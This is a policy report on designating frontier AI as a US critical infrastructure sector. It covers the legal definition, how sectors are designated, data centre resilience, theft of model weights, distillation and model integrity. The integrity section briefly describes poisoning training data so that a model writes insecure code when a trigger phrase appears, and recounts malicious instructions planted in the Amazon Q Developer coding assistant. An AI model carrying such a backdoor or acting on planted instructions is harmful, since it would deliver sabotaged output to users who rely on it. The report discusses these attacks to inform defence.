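# Designating Frontier AI as a Critical Infrastructure Sector

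## What critical infrastructure status means and why it is proposed for AI

Governments call systems and assets critical infrastructure when they are so vital that losing them would seriously harm security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples include power grids, waterworks, payment systems and hospitals. In the United States, private companies own much of this infrastructure, so the federal government protects it mostly by sharing information with the owners and offering them help, though it also regulates some industries. In 2026, a campaign group and AI industry lobbyists asked, for different reasons, for AI to be officially added to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, a step called designation. Former security officials predicted that this would happen.

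### The definition and the 16 sectors

U.S. law defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" that are "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. Congress passed this definition in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and it is codified in *Critical infrastructures protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5195c.

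The word "virtual" covers software and data, so an AI model can qualify, not just the building that houses it. "Debilitating" sets a high but unquantified threshold. "Incapacity or destruction" fits AI less easily, because Congress had in mind systems that stop working, and a thief who copies a model file leaves the original running.

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for Congress, traces this focus on assets and their loss to the counterterrorism worries of the time. It also reports that when the Department of Homeland Security applied the definition by asking states to nominate critical assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part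 of the same department) and others told Congress's auditors that the results were still of little use. An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that thirty years of stretching the term have made it less useful for setting priorities, a concern that also applies to extending it to frontier AI.

The statute contains no official list of sectors. Presidents have drawn that up by directive, and the current list has 16:

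- energy
- nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- dams
- water and wastewater
- transportation
- information technology
- communications
- financial services
- healthcare and public health
- food and agriculture
- emergency services
- government services and facilities
- the defence industrial base
- critical manufacturing
- chemicals
- commercial facilities

AI has no sector of its own, but existing sectors already cover AI companies to some extent. Information technology is a broad category, and data centres fall partly under it and partly under communications. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* quotes Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, who expects the government to cover frontier models one day, either through a new sector or an existing one such as information technology.

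### How the partnership works

Every sector has a lead agency, formally its "sector risk management agency", which helps owners identify threats, reduce risks and respond to incidents. The Treasury leads for financial services, the Department of Energy for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA leads for eight or nine sectors, depending on the source. As national coordinator, it also oversees the partnerships in all 16 sectors, including those that other agencies lead.

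Companies in a sector work with the government through two councils. The owners form a sector coordinating council, and the agencies that deal with them form a government coordinating council. Day to day, companies usually exchange threat information through an industry body called an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). If a bank finds unfamiliar malware on its network, it can send the technical traces to the financial ISAC, which circulates them so that other banks can search their own systems. CISA and the Treasury can add what they know from other sectors or from intelligence. If the malware exposes a weakness that many banks share, the two councils can work out a response over the following year.

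An industry can set up an ISAC without being designated a critical infrastructure sector. Space systems are not a designated sector, yet the industry set up a Space ISAC in 2019. Visner (2026), who chairs its board, told a House subcommittee that it has more than 120 members, a watch centre that has run since 2023, and agreements with several US agencies. Space does lack a lead agency. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who testified alongside Visner, described responsibility for it as scattered across CISA, NASA, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and others. This suggests that sharing threat information is a weak reason to make AI a sector, and that giving it a lead agency is a better one.

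Most of what critical infrastructure status entails is voluntary. The U.S. Code section calls for a "public-private partnership" and does not require companies to do anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal plans often depend on private owners' willingness to take part, pay for improvements and report their own breaches. Binding duties come from other laws. For instance, the Federal Power Act backs the mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for mandatory incident reports. Montgomery, who wants space to become the seventeenth sector, told the subcommittee that the designation was "not about regulating the industry".

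That is true of the designation alone, but it can understate the effect. Later statutes often adopt the 2001 definition by reference, so a company that gains the status may become subject to laws that Congress wrote with pipelines or banks in mind. CyberScoop also lists benefits of the status, many of them free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence.

It is unclear how much those benefits would be worth to an AI sector that joined the system in late 2026. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the legal framework that had let the paired councils talk in confidence. According to Montgomery, industry leaders then cancelled meetings and held back the findings of a cyber working group. A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived only in July 2026. Matishak (2026) reported in *CISA nominee LoSapio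 vows to bolster cyber defenses* that CISA has lost a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and has gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed director. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

### Frontier AI developers and their model weights

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model starts as a very large set of random numbers. During training, the developer runs text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until its outputs are good. The resulting numbers, called model weights, are stored as a set of files. Producing them takes enormous computing power and a lot of expensive research.

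Anyone who copies a model's weights can, with enough chips, run the model without having paid to develop it, and can retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA within days of the company giving researchers access. China has a further incentive to steal weights because US export controls limit the advanced chips its developers can buy for training, and a stolen model is already trained.

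Not every developer keeps its model weights secret. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy counted five major Chinese models released within about a month in early 2026, most of them in forms that outsiders can easily obtain and adapt. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private, and those models can do things a rival state would want. They can find software flaws, for example, which is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026).

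A state might also want to stop a model from running, or to corrupt it quietly so that it seems to work while giving bad results, because other people depend on it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while AI in turn needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A failure on either side can spread to the other. The paper is about the use of AI inside critical infrastructure. Whether AI companies are themselves critical infrastructure is a different question, but the argument that they are relies heavily on this use.

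In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. Iran said it attacked them because they supported enemy military and intelligence work. According to Montgomery, one strike caused little disruption to services, while the other cut off millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi from transport, food delivery and financial services. The attacks show that a state will bomb a data centre. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a frontier model went offline for a day, because they disrupted ordinary cloud hosting.

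Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information from those who should not have it) from availability (keeping a service running). The critical infrastructure partnership system developed mainly around availability, but the case for protecting frontier AI rests at least as much on confidentiality.

### How the idea spread in 2026

In February CyberScoop reported that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official who became its acting director that month, was discussing plans for an AI ISAC. According to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026), the House hearing on 29 April at which Visner and Montgomery spoke covered data centres, telecommunications and satellites, and the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, suggested that the current framework may not fully account for such systems. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, called on the President to designate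 AI as a sector. By November industry lobbyists had been pushing for designation for months. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) presents their campaign as a bid for more funding and surveillance, in which AI companies and federal law enforcement would trade information on American citizens amid growing public mistrust of the industry.

Andersen's own agency, CISA, has meanwhile been moving away from sectors. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reports that in March he advised officials not to hold rigidly to lead-agency designations, because he thinks working relationships should decide who takes charge. He has also said that CISA is turning from broad sectors towards the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose disruption would do most damage, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical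 Infrastructure*. By mid-November the agency had picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems, which did not require a new sector. According to Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, officials identified the companies behind the most important national functions, then kept those that five or six years of intelligence showed adversaries cared about.

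CISA has also had no visible part in the White House's newest AI work. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found the agency missing from public discussion of the President's AI task force, and outside experts worried that the task force would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

As of early December 2026, neither the President nor Congress has designated AI, or frontier AI developers, as a critical infrastructure sector or subsector.

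### The "supply chain risk" label is something else

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security", a federal designation different from critical infrastructure status. His department and Anthropic had been arguing over a contract in which the company wanted to rule out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, and gave the department six months to stop using its tools.

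This is a sanction. Duffy thought its most likely legal basis was a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company from contracts for certain national security systems with no notice and very little court review. The Pentagon had never publicly used it against any company. The other possible basis, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, would have required 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. In Duffy's reading, neither law allows an order that third parties stop all trade with Anthropic. The dispute went to court and was still pending in mid-April, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

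The label is about whether the government endangers itself by buying from a company. Critical infrastructure status depends on how badly the country would suffer if the company's systems failed, and it brings help, whereas the label brings exclusion. In principle, one company could have both. The six months that Hegseth allowed his department are some evidence of the dependence that a critical infrastructure designation is supposed to recognise.

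### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone drafting a designation for frontier AI must decide whether it protects continuous service, the secrecy of model weights, or both. The drafter must then choose a legal route, which could be a presidential directive, an act of Congress, or inclusion in an existing sector. The drafter must also define which companies are covered, decide whether to name a few of them as systemically important, and choose a lead agency with the staff and standing to deal with them. The terms must specify which incidents the companies report, which government services they receive, which security standards bind them, and what legal protections or liabilities they take on. Drafters in the UK and EU face most of the same choices under different statutes. Someone must also judge whether designation would make the models safer, or would mostly entrench the few firms that build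 them or send a signal.

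## Deciding what to protect, continuous service or secret model weights

A designation needs an aim before it needs a legal route or a lead agency, because the aim determines which companies matter and what they should do differently. For power, water and payments, the main aim is plainly to keep the service running. The main aim for frontier AI is less clear, because the worst thing a foreign state could do to a developer may be to copy its model weights, and the developer might not find out for years.

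Security specialists usually add a third aim, integrity, to availability and confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. Bombing a data centre harms availability, tampering with training data harms integrity, and stealing a copy of the weights harms confidentiality.

### When the service stops

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a third site, in Bahrain, to damage it. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones. The zones are physically separate but lie within 100 kilometres of each other. If one data centre fails, others in its zone take over the work, usually without customers noticing. If several fail at once, the remaining machines may not carry the load. The sites also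 had guards, fences and cameras, which keep out intruders but not drones.

The strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the region's redundancy was designed to withstand. AWS said most customers were running again by then because they had restored backups or copied their data to other regions (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). In this war, copying data to another country protected it better than spreading it across zones a short drive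 apart.

The American Security Project's think tank report *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) draws a similar lesson for AI. Its goal is "continuity of compute", which means keeping AI data centres working through attacks and accidents. It proposes making AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, under CISA, and adding much more spare capacity. A fully fault-tolerant design, known as 2N, duplicates the entire installation, including power, cooling and AI chips. To survive worse events, operators would also keep standby data centres elsewhere in the region or hundreds of miles away.

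The report puts the cost by 2030, on top of current projections, at no less than $500 billion for AI computing capacity and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. Both figures are thinly sourced. Footnotes attribute the first to a Bain report on meeting demand for computing power and the second to a commercial guide to data centre costs. Judging by their subjects, neither source costed a resilience programme. The figures still show roughly how much cheaper defences are than a second set of chips and the electricity to run them. That electricity is also hard to get. The American Security Project cites estimates that about 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, with power supply the main constraint.

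Even a well-defended data centre depends on equipment outside its fence. Americans for Responsible Innovation singles out large power transformers and the specialised substations that serve AI sites, which are often lightly guarded. A successful attack on one could take a facility offline for months, and most AI data centres have only short-term backup power.

Utilities and data centre operators control most of these remedies. A developer that keeps its weights at several sites loses computing capacity when one site burns, but it still has the model and can restart it wherever it finds enough suitable chips. Availability is therefore a better argument for designating data centres than for designating the companies that train models, unless those companies also own the data centres.

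### When someone alters the model

An attacker can also sabotage a model without taking it offline. They can poison the training data, for example by planting examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, or they can change the weights or the software around them. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that such damage is hard to spot because a model's answers vary with context and from one attempt to the next. It also describes a July 2025 attack in which someone got malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. The attack altered the product around a model rather than the weights, but it shows how many installations a single change can reach.

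Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on AI security, expects sabotage to become more tempting as AI does more of the work of AI research. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argues that a hidden fault could slowly waste a rival's computing power and make it lose the lead, and that the incentive for sabotage would remain even if China had caught up and had little left to steal.

Integrity fits infrastructure policy reasonably well. A water company that delivers contaminated water is failing to provide its service, even if it pumps at full pressure. A lawyer could similarly argue that poisoning a model causes its "incapacity" under the 2001 definition.

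### When someone copies the weights

The usual reference on the theft of model weights is a RAND (2024) study, published when GPT-4 was still among the leading models. Its feasibility estimates are now outdated, but people in the field still use its scale. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software or stealing a password. Others include finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine, inferring secrets from a computer's emissions, bribing an employee, sending a spy to apply for a job, and staging an armed break-in. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Eight were probably feasible only for a state or a comparably capable group.

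Strong protection against one route of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so RAND grouped defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the type of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and off local devices, monitoring of copies |
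| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, security rules for US defence contractors |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

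The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large and answers are small. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second. That is enough for well over 100,000 words of answers every second, but a thief would need about 23 days to get all the weights out, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would not work and would badly harm legitimate use.

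They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. One view was that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### How close the labs are

Labs do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would not meet SL2.

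Later evidence is patchy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies and lists weight security as a common component, but these policies are promises and don't show how secure the weights are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, treats three months of security blunders at Anthropic as signs of a low baseline. In late November Anthropic said it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security and other safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This evidence doesn't place any lab on RAND's scale, but it does suggest that a designer should not assume any developer can keep out a determined state.

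Besides secret weights, a rival would want the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An employee can give one away in conversation. The researchers found that the lower levels of protection resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. The top two levels would change how a company works, with sealed-off facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Protecting only weights would leave these techniques exposed, but extending a designation to cover them would reach much further into developers' daily work.

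### Where the aims conflict

Guards, staff vetting and supplier checks serve every aim because they make theft, sabotage and tampering harder. Beyond these, measures to keep the service running and measures to keep the weights secret start to weaken each other.

Redundancy is the clearest case of conflict between continuous service and secret weights. A developer that adds a standby site hundreds of miles away, as the American Security Project recommends, needs the weights there too, or a fast way to move them there. It then has two buildings to guard, two sets of staff to vet and more equipment to check. RAND instead recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of closely watched systems, and it lists extra copies with weaker security among the possible attack routes. Wide access also makes the weights harder to protect. If a power company runs a model on its own servers so that it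 can survive an internet outage, the weights are only as safe as the power company's network.

Isolation makes a service slower to repair and sometimes impossible to offer. Under SL5, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. SL5 also rules out any backup method of recovering encryption keys, so a developer that lost its keys could lose the model. RAND allows an exception to full isolation for weights in production use, because customers need access to the model. One of Thiergart's open questions is whether a lab could serve a model at all under SL5.

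Confidential computing may ease the conflict. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so a second site would be less of a risk if its operators could never see the weights in readable form. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on this scale, and it would not keep a data centre running during a power cut.

### Distillation

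In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. An attacker can send a leading model a very large number of questions and train a new model to imitate its replies. The new model is an inexact copy, but it can cost much less than the original research. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a White House memorandum in April 2026 described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models and told federal agencies to work with companies on sharing information and countermeasures.

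RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, but it fits neither aim well. The service keeps running, as the attacker needs it to. The weights are never taken, so isolation and encryption do not help, and the limit on outgoing data helps little because the attacker takes only answers. The model's ability leaks through the same channel that paying customers use.

The defences therefore have to be applied through the service. A developer can cap the number of questions per account, look for suspicious patterns, alter the form of the answers or refuse some customers. Each of these can inconvenience honest users, and an attacker can get round a cap by opening many accounts, perhaps at several companies. A shared warning system would help with that, and it does not require designating a new sector. IFP, a think tank, would give the problem to the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department,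 export-control officials, the government's AI standards centre and Congress. This group is better suited to dealing with fraud and illicit technology transfer than to protecting infrastructure.

### Sectors that already keep secrets

A defender of designation can reply that infrastructure policy has always been about more than outages, and that other sectors also have secrets to protect. Companies in the defence industrial base, one of the 16 sectors, hold weapons designs. Hospitals and banks must protect patients' and customers' records.

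The reply is right that a sector can aim for secrecy, but it is less convincing about the means. The secrecy rules in these sectors come mostly from defence contracts, privacy laws and the classification system, and would exist without the sector list. RAND's scale gives a rough idea of how much protection these rules offer. It uses NIST SP 800-171, the standard for defence contractors, at SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders. Protection against the most capable states comes at SL5, which is based on how Top Secret material is handled.

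Designated sectors have a poor record against such states. RAND inferred from US intelligence assessments that the requirements and resources available to critical infrastructure do not reliably keep foreign governments out. For example, the American Security Project recounts that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, and that the FBI identified about 200 compromised organisations. Those intruders were preparing for disruption, so infrastructure defenders already have to hunt for attackers who stay hidden. AI developers could use that experience, but they would be joining a system that has often found such attackers late.

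The government also cannot simply extend its own secrecy rules to the labs. Thiergart argues that security clearances take too long, that many key technical staff are not US citizens, and that strictly compartmentalising information would slow research too much. IFP recommends a compromise in which defence and intelligence agencies would agree guidelines for protecting weights and test them first in a government facility.

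### What each aim means for the design

If the aim is continuous service, the designation should name data centres and the power and network links they depend on. Its terms should cover backup power, copies at distant sites and rehearsed recovery, and officials can judge the results by hours of lost service. Hospitals and utilities that use AI would need a fallback, such as a second supplier. Models with public weights help here because any operator with enough chips can host them.

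If the aim is to keep model weights secret, the designation has to cover developers, including those that rent all their computers, and any cloud company that holds their weights. Unreleased models matter most, even though no customer depends on them. The designation would not need to cover public weights, because guarding one copy of a published file achieves nothing. It is hard to tell whether the protection is working, so the terms would need to require outside testing, in which hired experts try to steal the weights. The terms would also have to settle whether a theft that causes no outage must be reported. The most useful government help would be intelligence about attackers and support with vetting staff, more than help with restoring service.

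A designation can protect model integrity whether it aims for continuous service or secret weights. This requires regular checks that the weights in use match an approved version, and records of where training data came from. RAND's security levels include some checks of this kind, but their threat model excludes data poisoning, so a designation that adopted the levels unchanged would not address that risk.

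For frontier AI developers, confidentiality and integrity should come first. The evidence on outages is mainly about data centres, which a government can protect separately. AWS's customers could also recover from a backup, whereas stolen weights cannot be made secret again. The priority can vary by model. A developer could isolate its strongest unreleased model and run older ones from many sites. But the terms should specify which aim takes priority when the two conflict. Otherwise the engineer on duty during an outage will decide, and will probably put restoring service ahead of protecting the weights.

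## Creating a new sector in the United States

A US president can create a critical infrastructure sector by signing a memorandum. Congress has set a review procedure for that decision, but the last review took more than three years and left the list at 16 sectors. Anyone who wants to add frontier AI has to weigh a memorandum, which is fast but can be undone by the next president, against slower routes that carry more legal force.

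### Who recommends and who decides

Presidents have kept a list of critical infrastructure since the 1990s and have rearranged it often. A review that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) prepared for President Biden counted at least 12 changes since 1996. Congress set rules for the process in section 9002 of the defence authorisation act for 2021, part of the annual law on US military policy. The procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, has five steps:

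1. At least once every five years, the Secretary of Homeland Security evaluates the list of sectors, subsectors and lead agencies, in consultation with CISA's director and the heads of the lead agencies.
2. The Secretary recommends any changes to the President.
3. Within 180 days, the President reviews the recommendations and revises the list "as appropriate".
4. By the same deadline, the President sends Congress a report explaining why he accepted or rejected them.
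5. The government publishes any new designation in the Federal Register, its daily journal of official notices.

The law contains no criteria for what belongs on the list of critical infrastructure sectors. It does not bar a president from adding a sector without a recommendation or between reviews. Companies and campaign groups lobby for new sectors because the law gives them no way to apply.

It is less clear whether the Secretary can create a sector alone. In 2008 the Secretary created the critical manufacturing sector using a power that President George W. Bush had delegated, and elections became a subsector in 2017. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-22, contains the current list of sectors. It directs the Secretary both to "approve changes to critical infrastructure sectors" and to make recommendations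 to the President. A cautious drafter would get the President's signature, because opponents could argue that section 9002 now reserves the decision to him.

The last review ran late at almost every stage. Congress gave the Secretary until mid-2021 to report, but the report is dated 12 November 2021. Biden's reply, in the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022), took about a year instead of 180 days. Officials from 30 departments and agencies, sitting as the Federal Senior Leadership Council, then had to agree on a list. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the result went to the President in late 2023. He signed NSM-22 on 30 April 2024.

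The council works by consensus, and under NSM-22 it refers disputes it cannot settle to the National Security Council. Consensus probably favours the existing list of sectors, since an agency that stands to lose companies to a new sector can withhold its agreement. The next five-year review was due in November 2026 if counted from the 2021 report, or is due in 2028 if counted from the late-2023 assessment.

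### CISA's four-part test, applied to AI

The 2021 report, which CISA wrote for the department, included a framework for judging candidate sectors. It guides officials but does not bind the President. As Americans for Responsible Innovation summarises it, a new sector should meet four conditions:

- Its assets, systems or networks serve a shared function in the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety.
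- Existing regulation, policies and governance structures do not adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

The group's August 2026 report argues that AI meets all four. Its case is stronger on some than on others.

**Common function.** A sector is supposed to provide a function, whereas AI is a technique that banks use to spot fraud and grid operators use to predict equipment failures. Information technology also has unrelated uses, and it has been a sector for over twenty years. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include everything from chip production to the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A sector limited to frontier developers would meet the condition more easily, because those companies sell much the same thing, access to a general-purpose model on which others build.

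**Debilitating disruption.** The report gives plenty of evidence that people use AI. Federal AI contracts grew by almost 150%, to $675 million, in the year to August 2023. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Pentagon is making Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI system for military command, a long-term programme.

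None of this establishes what would stop working if the models failed. Some of the examples do not involve frontier AI, such as fraud detection, which banks have done for more than a decade with AI systems older than any current frontier model. One of the report's footnotes cites a 2025 study in which 60% of surveyed organisations had evaluated business-grade generative AI tools, but only 5% had put them into production. The 5% figure has probably risen since, but the study shows that many organisations had tried these tools without depending on them.

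The better argument is that many AI products run on models from a handful of developers, who train them on overlapping data. A single flaw could therefore affect hospitals, banks and software companies at once, and the report cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about such correlated failures. This concentration makes a debilitating disruption plausible, though nobody has yet demonstrated one.

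The risk that model weights will be stolen is the best reason for protecting frontier developers, but theft hardly counts towards this condition because it interrupts no service. CISA's 2019 list of 55 "national critical functions" uses a wider phrase, "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", which would cover sabotaging a model but not copying it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that no authority governs AI's risks at the scale its use demands. That is broadly right, but a designation would not provide that authority by itself. The group implicitly accepts this, since it separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for AI infrastructure and to have CISA form a task force to audit data centres and develop enforceable standards.

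The lack of a dedicated AI regulator also makes a sector harder to run. The Department of Homeland Security report says that existing regulatory power is a central reason for choosing an agency to lead a sector, so AI has no obvious lead agency.

**Benefit from coordination.** A developer can protect its own premises but cannot know what foreign intelligence services are planning or secure the power lines and chip suppliers it relies on. Under the group's proposal, the President would direct intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share the results with industry. The national risk plan would cover AI, and a lead agency could coordinate the use of emergency powers over production and help speed up building permits.

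Much of this could arguably be done without a new sector. The White House's April 2026 memorandum on distillation ordered agencies to share information with AI companies without designating a new sector. Sector partnerships also have an uneven record. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study that found strong participation in fewer than half of the 16 sectors, and a 2023 audit that found only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures to track whether its efforts worked.

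However, the 2013 study found that participation was strongest where companies had a strong trade association and faced a specific threat to their own business. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because there are few frontier developers and theft of their model weights is such a threat. But they compete fiercely, which may make them reluctant to describe their weaknesses to each other.

### Why space and the bioeconomy were left out

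NSM-22's drafters considered two new sectors, space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology and biological materials), and adopted neither. The 2021 report had advised the government to evaluate both. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, argued for a space sector because other sectors depended on space systems, which adversaries were already attacking.

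In the White House's *Background Press Call on the National Security Memorandum* (2024), an official said that space was "really a part of so many different sectors" that separating it did not make sense at that time. On the bioeconomy, the official said only that the council's members saw no need for a separate sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing press coverage, adds that officials did not think the bioeconomy's risks were unique enough.

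The group says AI is different for two reasons. The first is that regulators already had authority over the core functions of space and the bioeconomy, but no regulator has equivalent authority over AI. On the call, however, officials did not cite existing regulation as a reason for leaving out either one. The group appears to have inferred this reason from the Solarium report, which acknowledges that the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission regulate parts of the space industry.

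The reason officials gave for not making space a sector applies at least as well to AI. Much of the case for an AI sector is that AI is used throughout government, finance, energy and software, but a sceptical official could cite the same facts as a reason to refuse.

The group's second reason is that AI faces threats with no parallel elsewhere, such as data poisoning, distillation and the theft of model weights. This is a better answer to the objection about the bioeconomy. Distillation in particular has no close counterpart in power or water. But the group overstates how unusual AI is on theft and concentration. Defence companies also hold secrets that foreign states want, and a flaw in a widely used operating system can also spread across the economy.

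Proponents of an AI sector can therefore answer the bioeconomy objection well, but they can't answer the space objection well unless the sector is narrow. AI is used almost everywhere, but only a few companies train frontier models. A sector limited to those companies would look less like space and more like an ordinary industry.

Officials said on the call that they could reconsider the 2024 refusal before the five-year review if circumstances changed. At the April 2026 House hearing, Mark Montgomery, a co-author of the Solarium report, renewed the report's proposal for a space sector. Visner's account of the Space ISAC pointed to a more modest model. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants an AI sector that would include the data centres that the American Security Project would make a separate sector. A president who accepted both proposals would have to decide which sector included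 the data centres.

### NSM-22 is under review

NSM-22 rests on presidential authority, so a president can change it without Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) notes. On 18 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which gave the National Security Advisor 180 days to review NSM-22 and related directives and recommend what to revise, cancel or replace.

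That deadline passed in mid-September 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents the order called for were still not available, and it continued to treat NSM-22 as federal policy. Ordering a review of the memorandum did not cancel it, so its list of 16 sectors and their lead agencies was still in effect then, with a replacement pending.

A replacement would be a convenient place to add AI, because the White House would be rewriting the list anyway. The order's general direction is less helpful, since it calls for state and local governments to take a larger part in preparedness. Days earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had issued directives to shift most critical infrastructure risk management to the states. That may suit local water systems, but it makes little sense for a handful of AI developers whose main adversaries are foreign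 intelligence services.

### The new councils under ANCHOR-CI

Designation would bring AI companies into a partnership system that has recently changed. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council and several related bodies, including the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. On 1 July 2026 it published a notice in the Federal Register creating a successor to the council, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI.

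CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four types of council:

- sector councils, for the designated sectors
- cross-sector councils, for emerging threats such as newly discovered software flaws
- industry councils, for critical infrastructure industries
- regional councils, for particular parts of the country

CISA manages the system and appoints advisory members from companies, trade associations, state and local governments and elsewhere. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces new advisory body* (2026) says the members will review threats and vulnerabilities, share best practices and make recommendations to CISA and its parent department.

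The Secretary exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory bodies to meet in public and keep open records. CyberScoop presents this as a key difference from the old system, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the old councils could also claim an exemption in certain circumstances. Closed meetings are nearly essential for AI developers, since no company will publicly describe how someone nearly stole its weights. But they also prevent outsiders from seeing what a few powerful companies, meeting together, ask of the government.

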